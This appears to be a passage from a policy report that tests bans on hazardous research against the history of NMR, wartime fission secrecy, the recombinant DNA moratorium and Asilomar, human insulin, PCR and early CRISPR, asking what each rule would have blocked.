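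The idea also came partly from radar work. George Pake (Physics Today, 1993) follows the historian John Rigden in tracing Purcell's approach to the laboratory's push for shorter wavelengths. At 1.25 centimetres, the radar engineers found that water vapour in the air strongly absorbed the signal. Physicists who had studied how molecules absorb energy at one particular frequency could easily ask whether nuclei do the same.

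Bloch had similar wartime experience. After Los Alamos he moved to Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which developed radar countermeasures. National MagLab's *Felix Bloch* reports that this work helped him when he returned to studying nuclear moments.

A ban on military radar research would have threatened Purcell's experiment more directly than a ban on bomb research. But Rabi's experiment had needed no radar, and the war also interrupted Bloch's work at Stanford. No one can know how soon physicists would have detected resonance in solids without the war.

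### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, wanted to restrict nuclear results before anyone had discovered fission. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists should share findings in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history that draws on the participants' papers, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his proposed chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the form he had in mind at the time. They also found scientific secrecy alien.

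News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and if each split released enough new neutrons, the process might sustain itself. When Szilard raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

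On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, correctly suspecting that he was working on the same problem. Szilard warned of extremely dangerous bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and, after a long argument, had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

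Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris at the end of March with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would postpone printing. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that it could work but agreed to go along.

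Joliot-Curie refused in early April. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth attributes the refusal to a single published letter. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, doubted that everyone would obey a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting, and feared losing both credit and the money to develop nuclear power. The French also doubted that copies sent to several countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. They had also read a press report that wrongly suggested an American group had already announced their main result.

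The objection that the secret was already out was partly right. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, found that the prospect of a bomb was "common knowledge". But a measurement could still make a bomb seem likely rather than just possible. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but encouraging. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

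The secrecy plan revived a year later, after war had broken out in Europe. Szilard withheld one of his papers and persuaded others to do the same. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, working through a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers related to fission before printing them. He acted on his own initiative, and the US government took no part. His reviewers passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

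One withheld result may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a colleague had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which affected whether physicists could build a reactor with it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but the senior physicist at Columbia eventually sided with Szilard. German scientists later made a similar measurement, got it wrong and abandoned carbon. Weart thinks publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Nobody can show that the Germans would have used the correct value well, but the withheld result, the rival and the rival's mistake are all known in this case.

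Breit's committee dealt with fission, so magnetic resonance was outside its scope. Weart mentions no magnetic resonance paper among those held back, and Rabi's group continued to publish in 1940.

### Classification after the war

In November 1945 the head of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draw up a policy for releasing its results. In March 1946 the project issued a guide based on Tolman's work. The Harvard resonance paper had already been published by then. Horowitz's dates imply that the *Physical Review* received it on 24 December 1945, nine days after Pound saw the signal and more than seven months before Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data.

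The guides declassified most basic physics. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002), officials in 1946 released all nuclear properties of "non-classified substances", which presumably included wax and water. In 1948 they extended this to all isotopes, with exceptions such as the number of neutrons that fission releases. By 1959 the only exceptions for nuclear data were certain measurements on lithium and any revealing data from weapon tests.

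Some resonance research did go through declassification. In *Spin and magnetic moment of tritium*, Spence, Graves, Packard and Bloch reported the properties of a rare radioactive form of hydrogen whose production the government kept secret. The paper became number 618 in a series of declassified documents. The Monthly Catalog, a list of US government publications, gives clearance dates of 31 December 1946 for number 561 and 25 February 1947 for number 672, so officials probably cleared the tritium paper in early 1947, though the series isn't strictly in date order.

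The same four physicists had published a follow-up in the *Physical Review* by April 1947 (Bloch, Graves and colleagues, 1947). Physicists at Stanford had first detected resonance only about fifteen months earlier, so any delay from secrecy must have been shorter than that, and probably much shorter, since the experiment itself also took time.

Two other papers suggest that officials were not concerned about the method itself. In September 1946 they cleared one on the magnetic moments of the neutron and the deuterium nucleus. *Interpretation of triton moment* (Sachs, 1949), also in the series, is a theoretical discussion of the tritium result that the *Physical Review* had printed in August 1947. Theoretical and experimental papers could end up in the same series because both concerned tritium, while anyone could use resonance to study paraffin without asking permission.

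### Banning a field or banning a function

A field ban covers every result in a subject, in this case nuclear physics, regardless of its use. A function ban covers results from any subject that would help somebody make a bomb. A cumulative rule blocks a result only if it fills one of the last few gaps in what a bomb-maker needs to know. The table applies all three rules as though each had been in force at the time.

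| Result | Field ban | Function ban | Missing pieces | Why the verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabi's beam resonance, 1938 | blocks | passes | passes | It measures nuclei, but nobody yet knew of a route to a bomb |
| Neutron's magnetic moment, 1940 | blocks | probably passes | passes | Neutrons matter to a bomb, but their magnetism fills no gap |
| Resonance in solids and liquids, 1945–46 | probably blocks | passes unless read broadly | passes | It could help engineers to measure magnets |
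| Tritium's magnetic moment, 1947 | blocks | passes after review | passes | The substance is sensitive, but this property of it is not |
| Imaging, 1973 | probably passes | passes | passes | It is medical physics and adds nothing to a bomb |

The third row is the hardest to judge. Bloch suggested using resonance to calibrate the magnets of cyclotrons and mass spectrographs, and the Manhattan Project had used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. A cautious reviewer in 1946 could have decided that better magnet measurements would be useful for making a bomb. Under the missing-pieces rule, the same reviewer would have had to allow publication, because the wartime plant had already separated isotopes without NMR.

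That rule is also easy to apply to the rest of the history. Weart's partial list of the discoveries that showed how to build a bomb has nine entries, and none is a resonance result. But he compiled the list decades later, and a reviewer in 1940 would have had to guess at much of it. In 1938, before fission was discovered, a reviewer could not have counted missing pieces at all.

The field ban has a real advantage over a function ban, even though it looks foolish in this table. A function ban works only if somebody recognises what a result is for, and in 1940 two sets of authors did not. Louis Turner of Princeton didn't realise that a paper he had written pointed to an easier route to a bomb, and it went unpublished only because he had sent Szilard a copy. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published an essential first step on the same route because they hadn't connected their work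 with fission. A field ban would have stopped both papers without anyone having to recognise their relevance to a bomb.

A rule based on subject alone would also have stopped Rabi, Alvarez and Bloch. Breit's committee offered a compromise by using a paper's subject to decide whether to examine it and its function to decide whether to withhold it. This approach would not have withheld the resonance work, but it would have caught the Berkeley paper only if its authors or an editor had recognized its relevance to fission.

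### Would a ban have cost medicine its scanners?

The claim about medical imaging holds only if the rule is a field ban and starts early enough. A ban that began with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 would have come too late to stop the discovery. A ban that began with Szilard's appeal in February 1939 would have left Rabi's method in print but could have stopped all the work that followed.

Even then, somebody would have had to classify resonance as nuclear physics. Purcell called the measurement of nuclear moments the most direct application of resonance, which would support blocking the research. In his Nobel lecture, *The principle of nuclear induction* (1952), Bloch traced the method and its object back to spectroscopy, the study of how matter absorbs and emits radiation. A sympathetic official could have used that description to approve the research.

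The kind of clause for weighing benefits that Tudge had in mind when he defended precaution would have been little help. In 1945 the visible benefits were better measurements of nuclei and magnets. If Purcell didn't foresee medical imaging, a review panel could hardly have counted it in his favour.

The ban's effect also depends on whether it covered experiments or only publication. Under Szilard's plan, laboratories in the four cooperating countries would still have exchanged manuscripts, so Purcell and Bloch could have read Rabi's results even if the public could not. The secrecy would have done harm later, when chemists and doctors outside those laboratories needed to learn about the method.

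If a field ban had stopped both American groups, other researchers could still have found nuclear magnetic resonance. Towards the end of the war, Zavoisky discovered electron spin resonance in Kazan. It works on the same principle, but the radio waves or microwaves flip electrons instead of nuclei. An electron's magnetic moment is several hundred times that of a hydrogen nucleus, so the signal is easier to detect. A ban on nuclear physics might not have covered this work, and an American ban would not have applied in Kazan or the Netherlands. Anyone who had seen electrons resonate would have had good reason to try nuclei again, and Bloembergen's later success suggests that Gorter's sample had been good enough.

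The best evidence on the other side is how much Purcell's group relied on Rabi's work. They were trying to repeat his experiment in a solid, and they almost missed the signal even though they knew from his work what frequency to expect. Without his measurements, they would have had to search a much wider range. A worldwide ban on the field starting before 1938 might therefore have delayed resonance by years. An American ban starting in 1939 would probably have caused a shorter delay, because Rabi's papers were already in libraries abroad.

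A delay in the physics would not necessarily have delayed the scanner by the same amount. Twenty-seven years passed between the 1946 papers and Lauterbur's images, in which other researchers greatly improved the method's sensitivity and the computers that process its signals. If imaging depended on those improvements, NMR could have arrived a few years late without delaying imaging.

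## Recombinant DNA under a real moratorium

Nobody stopped the physicists who discovered NMR, so any estimate of what would have been lost under a ban is guesswork. Recombinant DNA offers better evidence because biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, accepted strict rules in 1976 and then gradually relaxed them. But they were worried about accidents and deliberately left weapons out of the discussion, which limits what the episode can show about a hazard-proximity rule.

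### From the first joined DNA to the Berg letter

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz of Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford described the group's plans to a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research institute on Long Island. The group wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals, to DNA from other sources. Robert Pollack, who was teaching the course, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought this was. *E. coli*, the bacterium that biologists used most, also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a strain carrying tumour genes might harm people.

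Berg's group joined the DNA in a test tube in 1972, but Berg decided not to put it into bacteria. Accounts differ on how much he gave up. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a history written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls putting the DNA into bacteria the natural next step, while the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that he had never planned to do it.

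Mertz's enzyme soon made joining DNA easy. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The genes worked, and the bacteria passed them on. When Boyer described the method at a scientific meeting that June, the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to make their request public.

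The Academy set up a committee under Berg. Its letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or combinations of resistance not found in nature;
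- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in cells.

The committee advised that putting other animal DNA into bacteria "should not be undertaken lightly", since many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. It did not ask anyone to stop this work, which some of its members had already done with DNA from frogs and fruit flies. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments.

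Time's *Doomsday* compares this appeal with the one physicists made in 1939. But Leo Szilard wanted to keep results from an enemy who could use them, whereas Berg's committee feared what might escape from a laboratory and did not object to publishing. Berg's appeal also worked better. Many scientists protested, but by all accounts everybody observed the pause.

### Asilomar, the NIH Guidelines and Cambridge

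The committee had also asked for an international meeting, which was held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives the number of participants as 155, including 21 journalists. Several lawyers spoke on the last evening. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt somebody. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the lawyers also warned that less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. Berg later told Grace that some scientists "blanched", and that the session changed the outcome of the meeting.

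The next day the participants voted by a large majority to let most of the research proceed if precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest was ordinary good practice, such as not eating in the laboratory. The highest required airlocks, showers on leaving and bacteria that could survive only in the laboratory. The statement still called for scientists to defer three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

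The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For each kind of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, from P1 for standard practice to P4 for the methods used with the deadliest known pathogens, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law, but NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but, according to Grace, always complied.

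The National Library of Medicine writes that none of the legal controls that federal, state and local legislators proposed in the 1970s became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, was an exception. In July 1976 the city council asked both universities to suspend experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, and it set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The suspension lasted about seven months. In February 1977, on the board's advice, the council allowed the research under an ordinance that added some local requirements to the NIH Guidelines.

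Scientists had gained experience with thousands of recombinant organisms, none of which seemed to cause harm. NIH substantially relaxed its rules in January 1979 and kept relaxing them afterward. In 1995, Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

Containment probably explains only part of this safety record. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had retested some of the weakened *E. coli* strains and found they could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild bacteria. If the strains were hardier than their designers thought and still did no harm, most of the organisms were probably harmless to begin with.

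### Why weapons were left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. Berg later explained that the scientists believed they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of an essay by the historian Matthew Cobb, says the organisers also avoided the subject because they expected it to provoke alarmist overreactions. They justified leaving it out by saying that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it.

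Some participants disagreed. The working group on plasmids wrote that military applications perhaps posed the greatest danger, and called for a treaty to ban the construction of altered microbes for any military purpose. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the existing convention would be read as prohibiting such work.

Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that, despite the convention, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. Harris reports that the programme employed about 65,000 people at its peak, and that its civilian branch concentrated on agents that could resist antibiotics and vaccines. It is unclear how much recombinant DNA added to the threat. Baltimore told Grace that anyone who wanted a biological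 weapon would still do better to start with a natural organism.

Asilomar provides no evidence that a rule of this kind can keep knowledge from a weapons programme, because its rules did not restrict publication and Soviet scientists could read the results as easily as anyone else.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is also weak evidence of how much a weapons rule would hinder research. Most scientists could satisfy the rules with better containment and carry on. A rule about knowledge would not have given them that option. Rules against misuse would also have been harder to relax, because thousands of uneventful experiments are good evidence that accidents are rare but almost no evidence of what a hostile government might do with the method.

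The episode is more useful for identifying which experiments a weapons rule would catch. In 1974 the committee listed antibiotic resistance and toxins because they would make an accident worse, and the Fink report and its successors list them because a weapon-maker might want them. The 1974 pause can therefore inform a test that considers only which experiments would have stopped, whatever the motive for the pause.

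### The race to make human insulin

People with diabetes relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Making human insulin in bacteria was among the first practical uses proposed for recombinant DNA. Eli Lilly, the main insulin manufacturer, sent a representative to Asilomar. A working paper for the conference gave factory production of insulin as an example of work that should wait until researchers had shown the bacteria to be safe. A review panel in 1975 could have weighed this benefit, unlike medical imaging, which Purcell didn't foresee when he discovered NMR.

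Three groups led the race: Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard, a group at UCSF, and Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded in 1976. The two university groups planned to copy the natural gene and started with rats, for which the containment rules were less strict.

The rules delayed the university groups even at this stage. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a Harvard biologist, moved her recombinant DNA work to Cold Spring Harbor because of the suspension in Cambridge. She returned in 1977, joined Gilbert's laboratory and was lead author of its 1978 report that bacteria had made a precursor of rat insulin. The UCSF group first copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, repeated the experiment with an approved plasmid and announced their success in May 1977.

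Human DNA was a bigger obstacle. The participants at Asilomar had been especially wary of random pieces of DNA from people and other primates, because these might contain a hidden virus that could infect humans. The NIH Guidelines required P4 containment for Gilbert's human insulin experiment, which Harvard did not have. In September 1978 his group took their materials to Porton Down in England, where the British government had a high-containment laboratory built for biological warfare research. The group came away with the rat insulin gene instead of the human one, because rat insulin DNA had contaminated their samples.

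By then Genentech had won. Its partners at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, had never needed human DNA. Insulin is a small protein made of two chains, and chemists had known its exact composition for years, so Keiichi Itakura's team could work out a DNA sequence for each chain and build it from laboratory chemicals. The scientists put the two artificial genes into separate batches of bacteria, purified the chains and joined them. They succeeded in August 1978 and announced it on 6 September. The same partnership had made somatostatin, a smaller hormone, as a trial run in 1977, and the South Seattle Emerald's summary mistakenly gives that year for insulin.

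The strict rules for human DNA did not apply to the artificial genes because those rules were based on where DNA came from. A sequence that chemists have assembled letter by letter can't carry a hidden virus. The Asilomar statement had already recommended only low-risk containment for purified DNA with a known, non-toxic function. As a private company, Genentech was also not bound by NIH's funding conditions.

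A stricter reader could have objected, because an aside in the same statement extended "toxic" to substances that might disturb the body's metabolism if a microbe living in it produced them, and insulin is a fairly obvious example. The ten-litre limit on cultures that make harmful products might also have applied to factory production. If either provision delayed the work, the delay was short, because trials in people began in 1980. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the product in October 1982, a little over four years after the laboratory success.

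### How long the delay was

The formal pause lasted seven months, from the letter to the end of the conference, but the most restricted experiments were delayed longer. Watson, who had signed the letter but soon turned against it, later recalled "a couple of year delay", which matches the two years between the letter and the NIH Guidelines. He directed Cold Spring Harbor, where tumour viruses were a major subject, so his own institute was among the most affected.

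The pause probably delayed human insulin by far less than two years. The committee had not asked anyone to defer work with the insulin gene, which is neither a virus nor a source of toxins or resistance. Genentech's route also depended on progress in making DNA chemically, which the pause did not restrict. At most, if the whole field lost two years and every later step was delayed equally, patients would have had human insulin in 1980 without the pause.

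Gilbert's group might not have been first even without the P4 requirement. It got bacteria to make the precursor of rat insulin only in 1978, just before Genentech made human insulin. The rules most clearly affected who won, because they hindered the groups that copied natural genes and barely affected Genentech, which built its own. If copying the natural gene had been the only route to insulin, the same rules could have delayed patients' treatment by months or longer.

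### Weapons rules applied to the same experiments

The table applies three rules to the early experiments as if each had been in force at the time. The outcome-based rule is the US funding ban of July 2026, and the cumulative rule has a threshold of one missing piece. The verdicts are this report's interpretation.

| Experiment | 1974 pause | Outcome-based rule | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
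| SV40 DNA joined to other DNA in a test tube, 1972 | blocks | review | passes |
| Mertz's easier joining method, 1972 | passes | passes | passes |
| Resistance genes put into *E. coli*, 1973 | unclear | review, then probably passes | passes |
| Frog DNA put into *E. coli*, 1974 | passes with a caution | passes | passes |
| SV40 DNA put into *E. coli*, not carried out | blocks | blocks | probably passes |

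Cohen and Boyer's experiment is the hardest to judge under the outcome-based rule. They deliberately created resistance to treatment, which is one of the seven listed outcomes. But they used a laboratory strain that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel, and natural bacteria already carried resistance genes. A reviewer today would probably see no serious threat to society, but one in 1973 might have been less sure, since both scientists signed a letter the following year asking others to defer similar work. The seven months between the letter and the end of Asilomar are a rough guide to how long a careful review could have taken.

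Putting SV40 DNA into gut bacteria would have fared worse. Nobody in 1972 could have dismissed the chance that the bacteria would cause cancer, and a cancer epidemic is among the most serious harms to society. The ban would have lasted until somebody produced reassuring evidence. NIH scientists published some in 1979, after they put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria posed little danger to mice. That implies a block of about seven years, though it could have lasted longer because the polyoma experiment was itself close to what the rule would forbid. Grace also cites the historian Sheldon Krimsky's view that NIH's few risk experiments left some core questions unresolved.

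The cumulative rule would have allowed all the experiments because they came so early. If the rule is applied to weapons made from natural pathogens, governments had already built them, so no piece was missing and joining DNA could not bring such weapons any closer. If it is applied to weapons made from engineered pathogens, too many pieces were still missing in 1973 for the addition of one to trigger the rule, although a reviewer could only have guessed how many.

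Here the cumulative rule allows a general tool that proved enormously beneficial, but it also allows the step that mattered most to a future weapon-maker. Asimov's question, whether a technology would overcome existing protections, identifies Mertz's method more clearly than either weapons rule does. Asimov uses the question to begin an assessment, not to decide on a ban. A ban based on it would have stopped the most valuable result in the table.

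### A cheap precaution or a needless burden

Berg defended the pause for the rest of his life. A quarter of a century after Asilomar, he conceded that "we overestimated the risks", but he thought caution had been sensible when nobody had data. He also believed that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. The National Library of Medicine says that the pause slowed progress only briefly and that shared rules helped the research proceed safely afterwards. Cobb goes further and says that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for Asilomar.

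The scientists on the other side include Boyer and Cohen, who had done the most to make the method work. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare" and the whole exercise counterproductive. Cohen compared it to a "witch hunt" in which people were afraid to disagree. David Hogness, another signatory of the 1974 letter, complained in 1977 that panic was about to create a "costly bureaucracy" that would hold back real benefits. His example was insulin, because supplies from animals were running short. According to Berg, many of his colleagues later said they should have known better.

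The critics are right that the work was harmless. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. In a retrospective test, nearly everything the pause blocked counts as a false positive. Hogness's prediction about insulin was much less accurate, since human insulin reached patients only five years after he made it.

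Supporters of the pause can also question the comparison. Without it, scientists might have faced legislation rather than being left unregulated, and laws would have been slower to relax than guidelines. Members of Congress proposed bills, and the suspension in Cambridge shows that politicians were willing to act. Nobody knows whether a federal law would have passed, but if it had, the voluntary pause may have prevented a longer delay than it caused.

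Both sides had interests at stake. Berg was defending his own decisions, while Watson's institute had lost time. Stanford and UCSF had also applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which eventually earned the universities and the two inventors about $255 million. Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference, but he kept quiet because the news would have made the attempt at self-regulation look like a way to get rich.

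The fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference in 2025 prompted new assessments. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves, not the particular rules. Wain-Hobson, in *Spineless. Again*, quotes the historian Susan Wright, who regards the conference as a political event designed to support NIH's earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls. She thinks the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications for this to succeed. The biologist Richard Roberts, who attended in 1975, still thought the meeting "was really good" and had happened for the right reasons.

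Roberts was less impressed by the anniversary conference, which drew about 300 people to Asilomar that February. He felt it lacked a clear agenda. This time the organisers included biological weapons as a topic, and the participants readily condemned them but reached no consensus on research with dangerous pathogens. According to Cobb, they hardly discussed gain-of-function experiments, although the organisers had explicitly proposed the subject.

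## PCR, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines judged step by step

Nobody paused work on PCR, CRISPR or mRNA vaccines the way biologists paused work on recombinant DNA, so a tester has to work out what the rules would have blocked. Each technology depended on a series of results spread over roughly two decades or more, and the early researchers mostly did not know where their results would lead. Blocking any essential step could have prevented the later ones.

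The agent-list rule here is the current US select agent list, which is a fairly severe test because much of this research is older than the list. The outcome-based rule is the US funding ban of July 2026, applied as if it covered everyone. The actual ban might not have covered some of the laboratories, because PCR came from a biotechnology company and a crucial CRISPR experiment from a maker of food ingredients. The cumulative rule guards against an engineered pathogen and has a threshold of one missing piece.

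### From hot springs to PCR

In 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected bacteria from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park, where Brock was studying how life copes with extreme heat. In 1969 they described a new species, *Thermus aquaticus*, which grew best at about 70 degrees Celsius. Alice Chien, a master's student, and her colleagues isolated the enzyme it uses to copy its DNA and published the work in 1976. According to *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*, a history of such enzymes, nobody foresaw how famous this one would become.

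The idea of copying a chosen piece of DNA in a test tube came from Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory, which was building genes out of chemicals. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe, Khorana and colleagues described the main steps. Heat separates the two strands of a DNA molecule. Short pieces of DNA called primers then attach to the strands, and an enzyme builds a new strand from each primer. *A Novel Continuous-Flow PCR Microdevice Operated by a Single Heat Source*, an engineering paper that reviews this history, presents the proposal as a way to make particular genes by repeating these steps. The proposal attracted little attention for another decade, according to *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis*.

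Kary Mullis proposed PCR in 1983 at Cetus, a company in California. His method used two primers, one for each strand, so that every new copy could serve as a template for more. In theory, each round doubles the number of molecules, so the 20 to 27 rounds of the early procedure could turn one molecule into between one million and 134 million. The first paper, published in 1985, described using the method to test human DNA for the mutation that causes sickle cell disease.

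The heat that separated the strands also ruined the enzyme, which came from *E. coli*, so someone had to add more each round. The Cetus team tried enzymes from several heat-loving bacteria and settled on the one from Brock's species. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*, a case study of how PCR reached the market, reports that David Gelfand and Susanna Stoffel led the purification, which took three weeks of overtime. The team published the improved method in 1988. With it, scientists could load a machine once and leave it to change the temperature.

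None of these steps needed a listed agent. The scientists worked with a harmless bacterium, enzymes, short pieces of synthetic DNA and human genes. The outcome-based rule would have passed them too, because no experiment altered a microbe that could hurt anyone. That rule's list of outcomes includes helping an agent evade detection, whereas PCR made infections easier to detect.

Even research that passes under the 2026 policy requires some work. According to Mondaq, institutions must evaluate all their life-science research, including projects nobody suspects of being dangerous, and the lead scientist must attest to the conclusion in writing before applying for federal money. If Brock applied today, he would have to certify that his research on hot-spring bacteria posed no threat to society. That would take him a few minutes and probably would not have prevented the development of PCR.

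### PCR and the making of genes

The cumulative rule is less predictable because it depends on what else people know. In 1970 Khorana's laboratory announced the first gene built entirely from chemicals. It was 77 letters long, whereas even small viruses have thousands. A reviewer in 1971 could easily have seen that copying DNA would help people make genes, since the laboratory was already making them, but would have needed a lot of imagination to foresee its use in a weapon.

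By the early 2000s this was much easier to imagine. Companies sold made-to-order DNA, and laboratories routinely used PCR to help make longer pieces of DNA from short ones. In 2002 American scientists reported that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. In 2005 others recreated the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, after researchers had used PCR to help read its genes from preserved tissue.

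A reviewer who knew all this would see few obstacles left to making a working virus from a published sequence, and would probably conclude that an easy way of copying DNA had removed one of them. The cumulative rule would then flag PCR, even though the 1985 paper had not changed.

Whether the flag becomes a block depends on what the rule counts. Biologists had been using bacteria to copy inserted DNA since 1973. PCR was far quicker but did not add a missing ability, so a rule that counts only missing abilities would allow it at any date. A rule that counts the remaining work could block it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 24 months of work left, including 12 months of copying DNA in bacteria, and that PCR cuts those 12 months to two. The remaining work falls to 14 months, so a rule that blocks any result bringing it below 18 months would block PCR.

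US officials have instead restricted particular uses of the technology. A screening framework described by the Congressional Research Service covers orders for synthetic DNA and purchases of the benchtop machines that make it. Wain-Hobson counts the revival of the 1918 virus among the experiments that the July 2026 policy prohibits. These measures would hardly affect a hospital running PCR tests.

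### CRISPR before anyone could edit with it

Yoshizumi Ishino came across CRISPR while reading the sequence of an *E. coli* gene at Osaka University. He found five almost identical stretches of 29 letters near the gene, separated by spacers of 32 letters. His group reported this in 1987 and said they did not know what it meant. Ishino (2022), in *Inspiration and encounters*, recalls that he returned to Japan from a post at Yale in 1989 and set up a group at the biotechnology company Takara Shuzo. The group focused mainly on PCR, which looked more promising than CRISPR at the time, and produced a highly purified version of the enzyme from Brock's bacterium.

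Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes in the early 1990s and later in many other species. In 2005 he reported that some of the spacers matched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. He suggested that a microbe keeps these fragments as a record of past infections and uses them to recognise the same virus again.

Two other groups published similar findings that year, and one of them provides the only real hit for the agent-list rule. Christine Pourcel, Gilles Vergnaud and a colleague in France were comparing strains of the plague bacterium, partly to find better ways to trace a strain's origin, when they noticed that new spacers came from viruses. The plague bacterium is on the US select agent list, so an American laboratory that grew the strains would have had to register, although one that handled only the extracted DNA would not. Registration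 would have burdened the work without banning it. Still, this research on a potential weapon, done partly for defensive reasons, helped to explain CRISPR's function.

In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues tested the idea at Danisco, a company that sold bacterial cultures for making yoghurt and cheese. Viruses can ruin a batch by killing the culture. The scientists exposed the bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had acquired new spacers matching the viruses' DNA. When they added or removed spacers themselves, the bacteria gained or lost resistance.

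On a narrow reading, the outcome-based rule would let this experiment proceed without review, because yoghurt bacteria are harmless to people. But doctors occasionally treat bacterial infections with the same general kind of virus used in the experiment, and resistance to treatment is on the rule's list of outcomes. A cautious reviewer could describe the Danisco experiment as a demonstration of how bacteria become resistant to a therapy, and send it for review.

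### The editing tool of 2012

In 2012, Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues turned the bacterial defence into a tool using Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA. Two short RNAs direct Cas9 to its target, and the team combined them into one guide that scientists could reprogram (Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2018, *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats*). The team showed this in a test tube. In January 2013, three laboratories reported that the system worked in animal cells, including human ones.

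The Cas9 protein came from *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes strep throat and some much more serious infections. The bacterium is not a select agent, so the agent-list rule does not apply, but under the 2026 policy a reviewer would still have to consider the seven outcomes. Cutting purified DNA in a tube produces none of them. If the reviewer instead considers what people could do with the knowledge, the 2012 paper and nearly every later improvement to the tool need review, because a general editing tool could help somebody pursue most of the outcomes.

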